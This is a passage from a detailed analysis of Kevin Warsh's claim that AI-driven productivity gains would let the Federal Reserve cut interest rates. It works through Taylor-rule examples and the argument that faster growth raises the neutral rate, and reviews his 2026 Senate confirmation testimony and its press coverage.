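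Hetzel proposed a way to set rates without estimating potential output. The Fed would watch for signs of strain, such as slower supplier deliveries, shrinking inventories and rising new orders. If these appeared, it would raise rates before inflation rose, whether or not AI was making workers more productive. He concluded that the Fed had no good reason to assume that AI should lead to lower rates. His proposal has an advantage over Warsh's because officials could check the evidence during the boom, but it might also lead them to raise rates over bottlenecks that new capacity was about to remove.

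Warsh does not mention the neutral rate in his column or in his reported remarks to Khan. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* recommended that he use it to present his case to the FOMC more rigorously. He would then have had to say whether AI raises or lowers the neutral rate.

### What the Taylor rule implies

The Taylor rule shows how large a cut these premises could justify. Let r* stay at 1 percent. Suppose that inflation is 3 percent and the output gap is plus 2 percent. The rule then gives:

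1 + 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 percent

If AI has lifted potential output by 2 percent while actual output is the same, the gap closes and the last term disappears. The rate is then 4.5 percent. If inflation also falls to 2.5 percent, because firms pass on some of their savings, the rule gives:

1 + 2.5 + 0.5 × (2.5 − 2) + 0 = 3.75 percent

| Case | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
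| Before the AI gain | 3 | +2 | 5.5 |
| Potential output rises 2 percent | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Inflation falls as well | 2.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Potential output and demand both rise 2 percent | 3 | +2 | 5.5 |

The total reduction is 1.75 points, of which 1 point comes from the output gap and 0.75 from lower inflation. In the last row, spending rises by as much as the economy's capacity to produce, so there is no case for a cut. Even in the favorable case, an increase in r* from 1 to 2.75 percent would cancel the whole reduction.

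The gain would also take time to build up. If potential output grew 3 percent a year instead of 2, the figures Warsh used, it would be 2 percent above its old path after two years. If the Fed cut rates by the full amount at the start, it would be responding to capacity that didn't exist yet.

These inputs are illustrative, except for inflation, which was close to 3 percent in late 2025. Still, the result weakens the case for large cuts. When Trump nominated Warsh, the Fed's target range was already 3.5 to 3.75 percent, so the favorable case would have justified leaving rates about where they were. Trump wanted a rate of about 1 percent. With r* at 1 and inflation exactly on target, the rule gives 1 percent only if the output gap is minus 4, meaning the economy is producing far less than it could. For AI alone to create that gap, it would have to raise potential output to 4 percent above what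 people were buying.

### Who defended the case

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the most prominent defender of the argument. In January 2026 he wrote on social media that the president wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind", and that the country could have another 1990s-style boom if the Fed did not hold it back. In February he told CNBC that the boom was in its "nascent stages". Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council and a finalist for Fed chair, agreed. By April, however, Bessent was more cautious, saying that the Fed should "wait and see" before lowering rates, according to Semafor's *Bessent*.

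Judy Shelton, an economist whom Trump had once chosen for the Fed's board, made an argument that Warsh had only hinted at. In remarks that Hetzel quotes, she said that the better way to fight inflation is to increase supply, and high interest rates hinder this because smaller companies need capital to hire and produce more. She told Nicolaci da Costa, in *Warsh Fed Will See Room For Rate Cuts*, that a supply-driven boom would let inflation ease further and give the Fed room to keep cutting. If she is right, lower rates partly create the capacity that justifies them. However, companies that borrow to expand first buy equipment and hire workers, which adds to demand before it adds to supply.

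The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, Warsh's mentor and former employer, defended Warsh's judgment more than his economics, saying that his work on private technology investments had given him a better understanding of how fast AI is moving than most macroeconomists have. Such knowledge is much more useful for judging whether companies will adopt AI quickly than for predicting how adoption will affect demand or the neutral rate.

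Support inside the Fed was narrower. Governors Christopher Waller and Lisa Cook, and Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as chair, thought AI could raise productivity significantly, but that is only the first premise in the table. The economist Nouriel Roubini, a critic of the argument, suggested that Fed governor Stephen Miran might share Warsh's view that AI would allow lower rates, and described both men as Trump allies (Roubini 2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics mostly agreed with Warsh that the economy was in a supply-side expansion like the one under Greenspan, but warned that large rate cuts during such an uncertain boom could overheat the economy and feed financial bubbles, making the next downturn worse.

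### The charge of political convenience

Warsh's critics pointed out that he had started to favor lower rates when Trump was demanding them. Bloomberg Law's *From Hawk to Dove* (2025), published two days before the CNBC interview in July, noted that he had warned about inflation as recently as 2024. He had also criticized the Fed that year for rate cuts he thought the economy didn't need, but less than a year later he was criticizing it for not cutting.

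The Economist tried to measure the change by using an AI model to rate nearly 200 of his speeches, television appearances and papers on a scale from hawkish to dovish, with doves tending to favor low rates. Before 2025 he had leaned dovish only during emergencies: the 2007–09 financial crisis, the pandemic and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. After Trump won a second term, Warsh repeatedly called for rate cuts. The ratings are rough, and Bloomberg described him as hawkish even during the worst of the financial crisis, but both publications found a clear change in 2025.

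In the July interview, Warsh said Trump was right to push the Fed publicly because it needed "regime change in the conduct of policy". Asked whether the next chair would be independent, he said yes, according to Newsquawk's *Kevin Warsh says he sees AI trends which could reduce costs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Warsh Says Fed Independence Is ‘Essential,’ But Limited* (2025) reported that he called independence in monetary policy "essential" but thought it did not extend to everything else the Fed does. He later told the Senate that Trump had never asked him to commit to cutting rates.

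Michael Bordo and Mickey Levy, economists who had worked with Warsh at the Hoover Institution, told Hays in *Bordo, Levy See Warsh as "Mainstream Central Banker" in Greenspan-Bernanke Tradition* that they expected him to stay as tough on inflation as his earlier voting record suggested.

The timing can't show what Warsh believed, because the AI boom and Trump's return to office happened at about the same time. Rapid progress in AI could have changed an honest person's mind between 2024 and 2025. But Warsh was already calling for cuts in July, when he described AI's effect on costs as a long-run one, so AI does not fully explain why he wanted lower rates so soon. A political motive would not make his argument wrong, but it would be a reason to trust his judgment less, and his judgment mattered a great deal because he was asking the Fed to act before the data could confirm he was right.

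## The objection that faster growth raises the neutral rate

If people expect AI to make them richer, they have a reason to spend more before the extra output exists, and the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps demand in line with supply, has to rise. Three Fed governors raised this possibility within four weeks of Warsh's nomination. The bluntest, Michael Barr, concluded in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". The objection challenges the premise Warsh had left undefended, that the neutral rate would not rise enough to cancel the gain.

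### Household saving

Suppose a household spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $102,000 next year. It will save an extra dollar only if the interest rate, after inflation, compensates it for waiting and for being richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to it. For waiting alone, it wants about 1 percent. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as spending rises, the 2 percent growth in its spending adds about 2 percent, so it needs about 3 percent in total. If it expects its spending to grow by 3 percent instead, it needs about 4 percent.

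Economists write this as:

r* = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and σ (sigma) is the household's willingness to shift spending over time. The formula comes from assuming that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −1/σ. A household is then indifferent between spending and saving when

(1 + r)/(1 + ρ) = (consumption next year / consumption this year)^(1/σ)

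For small rates, this reduces to r − ρ ≈ g/σ. The household in the example has a σ of 1, so one extra point of growth adds one point to r*. A household with a σ of 0.5 dislikes uneven spending more, so one extra point of growth adds two points.

Although a single household can borrow against next year's income, all households together can't, at least without foreign lenders, because next year's goods don't exist yet. If they all try to spend more now and the economy is already at its potential, prices rise unless the interest rate goes up enough to make them wait.

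The formula is a better guide to the direction of r* than to its level. If consumption grows 2 percent a year, the formula gives a real rate of 2 percent when σ is 1 and 4 percent when σ is 0.5, even for perfectly patient households. Both rates are well above the 1 percent in the Taylor-rule example. The formula also leaves out risk, inequality and government debt, any of which can move r* without any change in growth.

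### Firms' demand for funds

Firms also push r* up. As Jefferson explained in February 2026, productivity gains raise the marginal productivity of capital, which is what one more machine adds to output. A firm that borrows at 7 percent won't buy a server that earns 6 percent a year, but it will if better software raises the server's earnings to 8 percent. Firms then want to borrow more while households want to save less, so the interest rate has to rise to bring saving and borrowing back into balance.

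Barr described the same two effects. He had already raised his long-run estimate of r* modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity.

Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity Across the Economy" Panel*, thought the neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic because investment in data centers and chips was soaring even though interest rates were broadly higher than over the previous 20 years. Her inference is reasonable, since a rate that doesn't discourage investment can't be very restrictive. But most of the big technology companies behind the boom are extremely profitable, as Barr noted, and may keep building at rates that still hold back home buyers and small firms.

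### Gains that fade, gains that last and gains still to come

r* depends on how fast people expect the economy to grow, and not on how productive it already is. Musalem used this distinction to sort out the cases in the standard New Keynesian model, in which households and firms plan ahead but prices adjust slowly. The table gives illustrative numbers for each, assuming that σ is 1 and that households consume whatever the economy produces.

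| Productivity gain | Expected growth over the next year | Effect on r* |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour has jumped 1 percent, and a fifth of the gain will fade within a year | 0.2 points lower | Falls 0.2 points |
| Growth in output per hour rises by one point and stays higher | 1 point higher | Rises 1 point |
| Output per hour will jump 1 percent next year, but has not changed yet | 1 point higher | Rises 1 point until the gain arrives |

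A temporary productivity gain lowers firms' costs at once, while households save part of the extra income because they know it won't last. Inflation tends to fall, and the central bank can cut its rate. When growth rises permanently, households expect to keep getting richer, and their extra spending may push up wages by more than productivity reduces costs.

When people expect productivity gains that have not yet arrived, demand rises first and supply rises later, if at all. Musalem thought this was happening with AI in 2026, because share prices and investment had already jumped while the effect on aggregate productivity was not yet apparent. His view directly challenges Warsh's premise that supply would grow more than demand.

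The more transformative AI is, the weaker Warsh's case for low rates becomes. He had called AI the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes. In November 2026 he went further, telling a conference at the San Francisco Fed that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth substantially above its long-run average, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). In the model, sustained faster growth raises r*, so a modest gain that soon faded would be a better argument for cutting rates.

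Musalem thought the productivity recovery since the pandemic came mostly from automation and additional equipment and was less likely to last long. On its own, this view would give Warsh some support, because it points toward slightly lower rates. Musalem still opposed cuts because inflation was well above target and expectations about AI were adding to demand.

If output per hour unexpectedly jumps 1 percent and stays at the new level, people have no reason to expect faster growth afterward, so r* doesn't change. The economy has spare capacity until spending catches up. This is roughly why Austan Goolsbee saw more room for low rates in a surprise boom than in an expected one. By the time Warsh made his case, however, share prices already reflected high hopes for AI.

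The objection goes back to the 1990s. Musalem noted that Laurence Meyer and Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, had stressed that productivity growth raises real interest rates.

### The Taylor-rule example with a higher neutral rate

In the earlier example, AI closed the output gap and lowered inflation to 2.5 percent, which brought the prescribed rate down from 5.5 to 3.75 percent. That calculation held r* at 1 percent. If AI also raises growth by one point and σ is 1, r* rises to 2 percent:

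2 + 2.5 + 0.5 × (2.5 − 2) + 0 = 4.75 percent

More than half of the reduction is gone. If σ is 0.5, the neutral rate, r*, rises to 3 percent and the rule gives an interest rate of 5.75 percent, which is higher than before the AI gain.

The order of events also matters, because expectations can change in a few months while capacity takes years to build. The next table follows the example through time with a σ of 1. The second row leaves inflation and the output gap unchanged, which favors Warsh's case, because higher expected incomes would probably raise both.

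| Stage | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI gain | 1 | 3 | +2 | 5.5 |
| People expect faster growth, but it has not begun | 2 | 3 | +2 | 6.5 |
| Capacity has caught up with demand | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.75 |
| Inflation is at target, growth is still faster | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inflation is at target, growth is back to its old pace | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Once inflation is on target and the output gap is closed, the rule reduces to r* plus 2. Productivity can then affect the policy rate only through r*, and faster growth raises r*. The Fed therefore has the room for cuts that Warsh described only while inflation or the output gap is still coming down. Even without an AI boom, it could have reached 3 percent by restraining demand for long enough.

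Still, the third row is well below the first. A chair could argue that AI had made rates lower than they would otherwise have been at that stage, which is the weaker version of Warsh's claim. The objection is a much bigger problem for the stronger version, in which the Fed cuts rates early because it expects the gains.

### What the Fed should do while it waits

In February, Jefferson did not treat a higher r* as a reason to raise rates. He thought strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down. He also thought the Fed could give supply time to develop without restraining demand as a precaution, as long as people trusted it to return inflation to 2 percent. He warned only that AI-related demand could raise inflation temporarily if the Fed did not offset it.

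By November, Jefferson was telling a Brazilian central bank conference that the AI buildout was already pushing up demand and inflation (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He also thought productivity gains might later push prices down, though he did not estimate when, so his remarks count against Warsh on timing more than on theory.

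Musalem wanted the Fed to restrain demand first and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrived. If they didn't, the Fed would at least have avoided making inflation worse. He pointed to the 1970s, when policymakers overestimated productivity growth and the economy's potential, and blamed inflation on oil and other forces outside monetary policy. That experience undermines Warsh's premise that the Fed can recognize a gain in time, since officials can also see gains that aren't there. But if the gains are real, waiting will keep output and employment lower than necessary until the Fed is convinced.

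Judy Shelton argues that cheap credit helps create new capacity. If so, high rates would do more harm, because they would also delay the productivity gains. Musalem accepted that investment in new technology depends on borrowing costs, but he thought the argument required faith both that the technology would prove worthwhile and that the Fed's rate would meaningfully affect investment in it. If people came to doubt that inflation would return to target, lenders would demand higher long-term rates, and investment would fall anyway.

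Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, tested this trade-off in a New Keynesian model in which firms have to retrain workers and reorganize before they can benefit from a new technology. A permanent 1 percent improvement in what the technology makes possible immediately raises their spending on this preparation by about 7 percent. Measured total factor productivity falls by about 0.4 percent because firms divert staff and equipment from ordinary production. Hours worked rise by 1.4 percent. Workers earn and spend more before there is much more to buy, so inflation rises.

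The economists then had the model's central bank fight inflation more aggressively. Hours rose by only 0.6 percent and inflation rose by about 0.2 percentage points less than before, but firms prepared for the technology almost as much. If this is right, low rates would do little to bring the productivity gains forward.

However, the result depends heavily on Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's assumption that the technology is nearly useless without the preparation, which gives firms a strong reason to go ahead at almost any interest rate. Their evidence from large American banks does not depend on the model. From early 2023, a bank's credit commitments for investment by companies in the industries behind the AI buildout grew about 6 percent more than its commitments to other customers, even though those companies' loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. But these companies sell computing hardware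 and digital services for the buildout. A hospital or an insurer deciding whether to reorganize around AI may care more about borrowing costs.

They also simulated a bubble, in which firms prepare for a breakthrough that never comes. Investment collapses, output drops below where it would have been, and inflation falls below target. A central bank would then have good reason to cut rates, but the reason would be that AI had failed to deliver the productivity gains on which Warsh bases his case.

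### A poll of economists

A few days after the nomination, the University of Chicago's Clark Center (2026) asked a panel of academic macroeconomists how the AI boom would affect PCE inflation and the neutral real rate over the next two years. It received 45 answers on inflation and 44 on the neutral rate.

The Korea Economic Daily's *"AI boom could enable rate cuts"—economists push back on Warsh's claim* reports that about 56 percent of the economists surveyed expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, while 32 percent expected it to raise the neutral rate by 0.2 to 0.5 points. That leaves no more than about one in eight who expected AI to lower the neutral rate by 0.2 points or more. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* reproduces a Financial Times passage saying that top academics had "dismissed" Warsh's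 claim.

That was true of his claim about the near future, but most of the panel did not endorse the opposite claim either. Jonathan Wright, a Johns Hopkins professor and former Fed economist, did not see the boom as a deflationary shock but also thought it unlikely to cause a major surge in inflation soon, according to the Asia Business Daily's *'Kevin Warsh Is Wrong'*. In the Taylor-rule example, even the increase that the 32 percent expected would raise the prescribed rate only from 3.75 percent to between 3.95 and 4.25 percent. The poll is therefore better evidence against Warsh's premise that the gains will come soon enough to matter than for a large rise in r*. The poll also covered only two years, and many economists who expected little from AI in that time may expect a lot from it over ten.

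The center's later polls on interest rates are less informative about AI. In early March, more than 60 percent of respondents expected rates to end 2026 lower, but by June a small majority of 47 expected an increase of at least a quarter point. The Financial Times' *Economists bet on higher rates as Kevin Warsh takes reins* attributed the change to inflation caused by a sharp rise in fuel costs.

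### Transformative AI and the bond market

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the saving argument to extreme outcomes from AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a 2024 working paper. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarizes their reasoning. People have little reason to save if they expect that AI will soon make everyone rich or kill everyone. Either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates, so those rates could partly reveal what investors believe about AI.

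With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, the formula gives a real rate of about 11 percent if people expect consumption to grow 10 percent a year. A 2 percent annual chance of human extinction would act like extra impatience and add about two points. Investors in 2026 were lending to the US government for far less than 11 percent, so either few of them expected such growth or they don't save as the formula assumes. Warsh was talking about perhaps one extra point of growth, and an effect of that size is much harder to detect in bond prices.

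Attempts to find evidence that AI is raising the neutral rate have not supported the objection. PIMCO, a large bond investor, found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models. It attributed around half of the decline to a smaller term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long-term bonds. One possible reason is that faster productivity growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. That could lower long-term borrowing costs without giving the Fed a reason to cut its rate, but it doesn't explain the other half of the decline.

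*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examined why many estimates of r* had risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. It looked at how markets moved in short periods around news and found that neither AI developments nor news about government finances explained the increase. This is decent evidence against the view that AI had already raised r* substantially. It is weaker evidence about the future, because studies of this kind detect only surprises. If investors became more optimistic about AI gradually, over months of using it, no single announcement would show the effect.

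### Other reasons r* might not rise

Growth and r* have not moved closely together in the past. Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues (2025) say that r* has declined steadily in recent decades, a period that includes the productivity boom of 1996 to 2004. Other forces must have outweighed the effect of faster growth. Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues list AI among the shocks that could start to raise r* again, but over the coming decades.

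The years since 2020 fit the formula better. Jefferson put productivity growth at 2.2 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, against 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. The extra 0.7 points would account for a one-point rise in r* if σ were about 0.7. But this is a single episode, and large government deficits or other factors could have produced the same rise. A loose link between growth and r* gives Warsh only limited support, because it makes r* harder to predict and gives no reason to think r* will remain stable.

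Barr suggested that the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace as the gains from earlier innovations fade. There would then be no faster growth to raise r*, or to hold inflation down as Warsh expects.

A better reply is that AI could lower the neutral rate by shifting income from workers to owners of capital. The formula treats the economy as one household, but wealthy people save much more of an extra dollar than workers do. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 40. If AI moves $100 billion of income from workers to owners, spending falls by $50 billion, and the Fed needs a lower rate to keep demand up. Musalem and Cook both acknowledged that greater inequality could lower r*. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, found that estimates of r* had moved closely with the share of GDP going to wages.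 According to a Reuters column, he argued that talk of permanently higher bond yields was "probably wrong" unless that share recovered. He expected the share to recover, because he thought AI would mostly support existing jobs and workers would demand more of the gains.

This reply would justify lower rates but give up much of Warsh's case. He argued that AI would let the economy grow quickly without inflation, whereas here the Fed cuts rates because workers can't afford to buy what the economy produces. The effect may also come late. Fornaro and Wolf showed that a shift of income from workers to owners could cause an "AI slump", with fewer hours worked and inflation below target. But when Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan accounted for the investment that firms need before they can automate, demand and inflation rose first. And in 2026 owners were spending as well as saving, since Musalem saw rising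 share prices supporting consumption.

Fear of losing a job can also raise saving. The household that expects to spend $102,000 next year needs an interest rate of about 3 percent to save. Suppose it also faces a 2 percent chance of having to cut its spending to $50,000, but would spend enough more in the good case to keep the average at $102,000. With a σ of 1, the rate it needs falls to about 1.9 percent, because a dollar saved would be worth much more if it had to make that cut. This drop is enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of growth.

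Barr thought widespread unemployment was possible if companies adopted AI extremely fast, though he considered the evidence in early 2026 more consistent with gradual adoption. Greenspan had seen a milder fear of job loss in the 1990s, when he thought insecure workers were accepting smaller raises. He found that such fear can pass quickly, so it is a poor reason to expect r* to stay low for years.

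Finally, AI may need less new capital once companies have built most of the data centers. Cook said that the neutral rate could fall back when the productivity gains were more fully realized. But investment may drop less than after a railroad or highway boom, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than track and concrete. Even a finished data center will need regular spending on replacements. Barr noted that companies have traditionally written chips off over three years, although some now assume five or more.

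The decline in r* could also be slow to arrive. Continuum Economics' *Warsh, AI and Lower Policy Rate?* estimated that AI's full effect on economy-wide productivity could take three to ten years. A Fed chair's term lasts four years, so Warsh could spend most of his term in the period when AI is adding to demand and the case for lower rates is weakest.

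## What Warsh told the Senate in April 2026

At his confirmation hearing, Warsh told senators that AI could add considerably more to supply than to demand, a premise he had mostly assumed before his nomination. He gave a rough figure for the effect on demand but none for supply. He would not say that interest rates should therefore fall, and he warned that the Fed couldn't count on the gains. He did not give a date or size for a rate cut, or say what evidence would justify one, either at the hearing or in his written answers.

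The Senate Banking Committee, which considers Fed nominees before the full Senate votes, held the hearing on Tuesday, April 21, 2026. A story by the Indian news agency ANI, published by Editorji as *AI could boost growth, but Fed needs better data first* (2026), wrongly put it on Monday. Much of the session concerned Warsh's independence from Trump and his undisclosed investments. In *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh* (2026), Warsh said that America's growth potential "is rising" but mentioned neither AI nor lower rates. He discussed AI only in answer to questions, sometimes when the senator had asked about something else.

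### The estimate of demand and supply

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, questioned him most closely. According to Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*, she reminded him that he had called AI structurally disinflationary and said central bankers must make a bet. She asked what would happen to policy if the productivity surge didn't come. Warsh said the Fed needed better data and should study the possible gains more deeply. He said he did not claim perfect knowledge, "but I do have an intuition."

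She then asked how much his view on interest rates depended on the gains showing up quickly. He did not say, but he guessed that spending on data centers and other equipment would raise demand by "a few tenths of 1%". He said the increase in potential output "could be considerably bigger", but added: "We don't know that. We can't bank on that".

Warsh offered no data or study for either half of the estimate. He came closest to giving evidence in an exchange with Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, when he said he had revised his beliefs over the previous six to twelve months as he saw how fast AI models were improving. That is a good reason to expect more from the technology, but much weaker evidence about how quickly companies will adopt it or how much people will spend in the meantime.

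His figure for demand also covers only investment. It leaves out what households spend from stock market gains or borrow against the higher incomes they expect, which Alberto Musalem and other Fed officials had stressed. He also compares the sizes of the two effects but not their timing. Because the spending on data centers comes first, demand could outpace supply for years even if the supply effect is eventually several times larger.

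David Doyle, head of economics at the financial group Macquarie, thought Warsh's description implied falling inflation, because supply would grow faster than demand and leave more spare capacity. But he noted that higher productivity and profits had in the past set off surges in business investment that pushed up the neutral rate. He also saw growing evidence that AI-related demand was already raising technology prices, according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’* (2026).

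### Kennedy and Van Hollen

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he had heard over the previous few months that AI makes workers so productive that companies don't have to raise prices, so inflation isn't a problem and the Fed can cut rates. He asked Warsh, "Do you really believe that right now?" Warsh replied, "No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI."

Kennedy's summary was blunt but fairly close to what Warsh had told Sadi Khan in December. When Kennedy pointed out that Warsh had said as much, Warsh began to describe how disruptive AI would be, but Kennedy cut him off because his time was running out. It is therefore unclear whether Warsh was rejecting the whole argument or only the words "right now". The second reading fits better with the rest of his testimony, since he later told other senators that AI could make the Fed's job on inflation easier over time.

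Kennedy was worried that much of the talk about productivity was "hype by people who want to sell stock". A motive to exaggerate doesn't make companies wrong, but it is a reason to discount the company anecdotes Warsh had relied on in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted in a written question that Warsh had invested in several dozen crypto and AI-related companies. Warsh had agreed to sell nearly all his financial assets.

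Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, started from the textbook view that rate cuts support a weak economy but can raise inflation. Warsh generally agreed, but added that the supply side was "changing dramatically" and that the economy's potential was growing quickly, which made the Fed's decision difficult.

Van Hollen then asked whether the cut Trump wanted, to 1 percent or lower by the end of the year, wouldn't push up prices in an economy with decent growth. Warsh said he didn't believe in previewing decisions. When Van Hollen explained that he was asking how Warsh thought about the economy, not how he would vote, Warsh said it was hard to judge interest rates separately from the Fed's balance sheet. Van Hollen called it "just implausible" that AI could raise productivity enough by the end of the year to allow such a cut without higher prices.

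Warsh objected only to the timing. He said a decision made that day would probably reach the real economy six, nine or twelve months later, so it made little sense to judge it by its immediate result. That is fair, since productivity between October 2026 and April 2027 would matter more for an April 2026 cut than productivity in April. But the lag allows only a few more months for AI to raise productivity, and Warsh had said in December that the gains would probably take a while to spread.

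### What the estimate would justify

The Taylor rule shows how large a cut Warsh's estimate could support. The table shows how far the prescribed rate falls for different increases in supply, assuming that AI raises demand by 0.3 percent, the policy rate was right to begin with, and inflation and the neutral rate stay the same. The balanced-approach rule gives the output gap twice the weight that the Taylor rule does. Supply is in percent, and the other columns are in percentage points.

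| Increase in supply | Change in output gap | Change in rate, Taylor rule | Change in rate, balanced-approach rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1.7 | −0.85 | −1.7 |
| 5.5 | −5.2 | −2.6 | −5.2 |

An increase in supply of 1 or 2 percent would be "considerably bigger" than a few tenths, and under the Taylor rule it would justify one to three quarter-point cuts. The 1 percent interest rate Trump wanted would have required a cut of about 2.6 points. To justify that, supply would have had to rise by about 5.5 percent under the Taylor rule, or about 3 percent under the balanced-approach rule. American productivity was growing by about 2.4 percent a year, so to reach 5.5 percent, AI would have had to add more than two years' worth of normal gains in a matter of months. Van Hollen's word "implausible" fits a cut of that size, but he didn't ask about a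 smaller one, which is easier to defend.

Warsh did not say whether he meant a one-time increase or faster growth every year. If AI adds 0.3 points a year to demand and 1 point a year to supply, the output gap lowers the prescribed rate by 0.35 points each year. But in the simple saving model, one extra point of expected growth also raises the neutral rate by a full point when σ is 1. The rule would then prescribe a higher rate than before for nearly three years. An immediate half-point fall in inflation would shorten that to about nine months, so the length of this period depends heavily on how soon companies pass on their cost savings.

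Warsh told Senator Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, that the economy was "close to full employment", though he added that nobody knows the right number. Axios took this to mean that, unlike Fed governor Christopher Waller, he would not base a case for rate cuts on a weak job market. If the economy had little slack in April, room for cuts had to come from capacity that AI had yet to create, lower inflation, or a smaller Fed balance sheet.

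He spoke most directly about lower rates when he returned to his separate argument about the Fed's balance sheet. He told Raphael Warnock, a Democrat from Georgia, that if the Fed had kept its bond holdings small, "I think interest rates could be lower".

### Poor data and old models

Warsh was more specific about the faults of inflation data than about how to measure productivity. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat from Nevada, noted that core inflation was about 3 percent and asked whether tariffs explained the excess. Warsh said they did not and called the data "quite imperfect". He said core inflation was a rough guess at the underlying trend and that the Fed no longer needed to rely on it. He preferred trimmed averages, which drop the most extreme price changes before averaging the rest.

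He also wanted the Fed to work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics and private companies on a survey of a billion prices. He was most interested in the median price change, which he described as the change in "that 500 million and one price". A sudden jump in the price of beef or gasoline would hardly affect the median.

Better inflation data could justify lower rates even without productivity gains from AI. If underlying inflation were half a point lower than the core figure, the Taylor rule would prescribe a rate 0.75 points lower. Warsh told Cortez Masto that his preferred measures were still too high but that the trend was "quite favorable". The count of price increases he presented at Jackson Hole in August was less encouraging. Cortez Masto said she hoped he was right, but that people were struggling with high costs now and she didn't know how long his theory would take to help them.

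Warsh told Bill Hagerty, a Republican senator from Tennessee, that the Fed should revisit its models because AI was approaching "something like escape velocity". He said the Fed needed models it could use to assess whether AI could make inflation easier to control over time, and how it would affect employment.

In the same answer he said that "we don't have a long time to do new studies". In the transcript, he was talking about how to reform the Fed. The reason he gave for hurrying was a "short window" to bring inflation back down, which if anything favors higher rates. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, instead presented the remark as a warning about shifts in productivity and jobs.

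Warsh told Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, that because "we don't know the state of AI", central bankers should be humble and able to react when they have good data. He also said that interest rates "need to be forward-looking". Both points are sensible but hard to reconcile. Good productivity data arrive late, often years late after revisions, so a Fed that waited for them could not be very forward-looking.

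Warsh was less sure about jobs than about output. Moreno asked whether AI could cause an employment shock, especially in entry-level office work. Warsh rejected the idea that the economy has a fixed number of jobs, which economists call the lump of labor fallacy, and expected new kinds of work to appear within two or three years. But he said the Fed had to think hard about the lag between higher output and the effects on workers. Lisa Cook had argued in February that rate cuts might do little to relieve the kind of unemployment such a lag could produce.

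### The "excuse" quotation

Blunt Rochester warned against using AI as "an excuse for making good policy", and added that "too many families' lives depend on it". She said this after Warsh had finished answering, as a criticism of where she feared his argument would lead. MeriTalk correctly attributed the line to her, but the ANI story attributed it to Warsh.

The wording is odd even as she said it, because good policy doesn't need an excuse. She almost certainly meant an excuse for bad policy, or for failing to make good policy. The misattribution still spread to New Kerala's *AI could boost growth, but Fed needs better data first*, which listed the warning among the story's main points.

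ANI also misattributed two of Moreno's statements to Warsh, one on the merits of the interest rate tool and one saying that working Americans were better off than three years earlier. Warsh had agreed with the first but responded more cautiously to the second, saying that inflation was improving but there was "more work to do".

The error about AI matters most because it misstates Warsh's position. ANI reported that the Fed must first get better data and resist betting on gains that may not come. Warsh did not say that the Fed should wait for better data before acting, and it was Blunt Rochester who objected to "making a bet" and said the surge might not come. Warsh agreed that the Fed couldn't bank on the gains, but said that because monetary policy works with a delay, "you have to make some informed judgments." He added that if those judgments proved wrong, officials had to "call the flag"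 on themselves and correct them.

### The written answers

After the hearing, Blunt Rochester sent Warsh further questions about the standard he hadn't given. She asked what criteria he would use before building expected productivity gains into rate decisions, how he would distinguish gains that had occurred from those he merely expected, what would show that his assumptions were wrong, and what he would do then. She also asked for new data sources, a timeline and the steps he planned over the next twelve months.

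Warsh answered these and related questions, thirteen in all, in five sentences across three replies. His replies in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh* contain no threshold, indicator or timeline. On the criteria for acting, he wrote that measurements of productivity "are often lagging and inaccurate" and that he looked forward to evaluating them better with his colleagues.

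He was right about the measurements, as the revisions to the 1990s figures show. But this makes Blunt Rochester's question more important. If official statistics can't confirm or rule out a productivity boom in time, a chair who wants to act early needs other evidence, such as the profit margins that Greenspan cited and his colleagues could check, and Warsh gave senators none.

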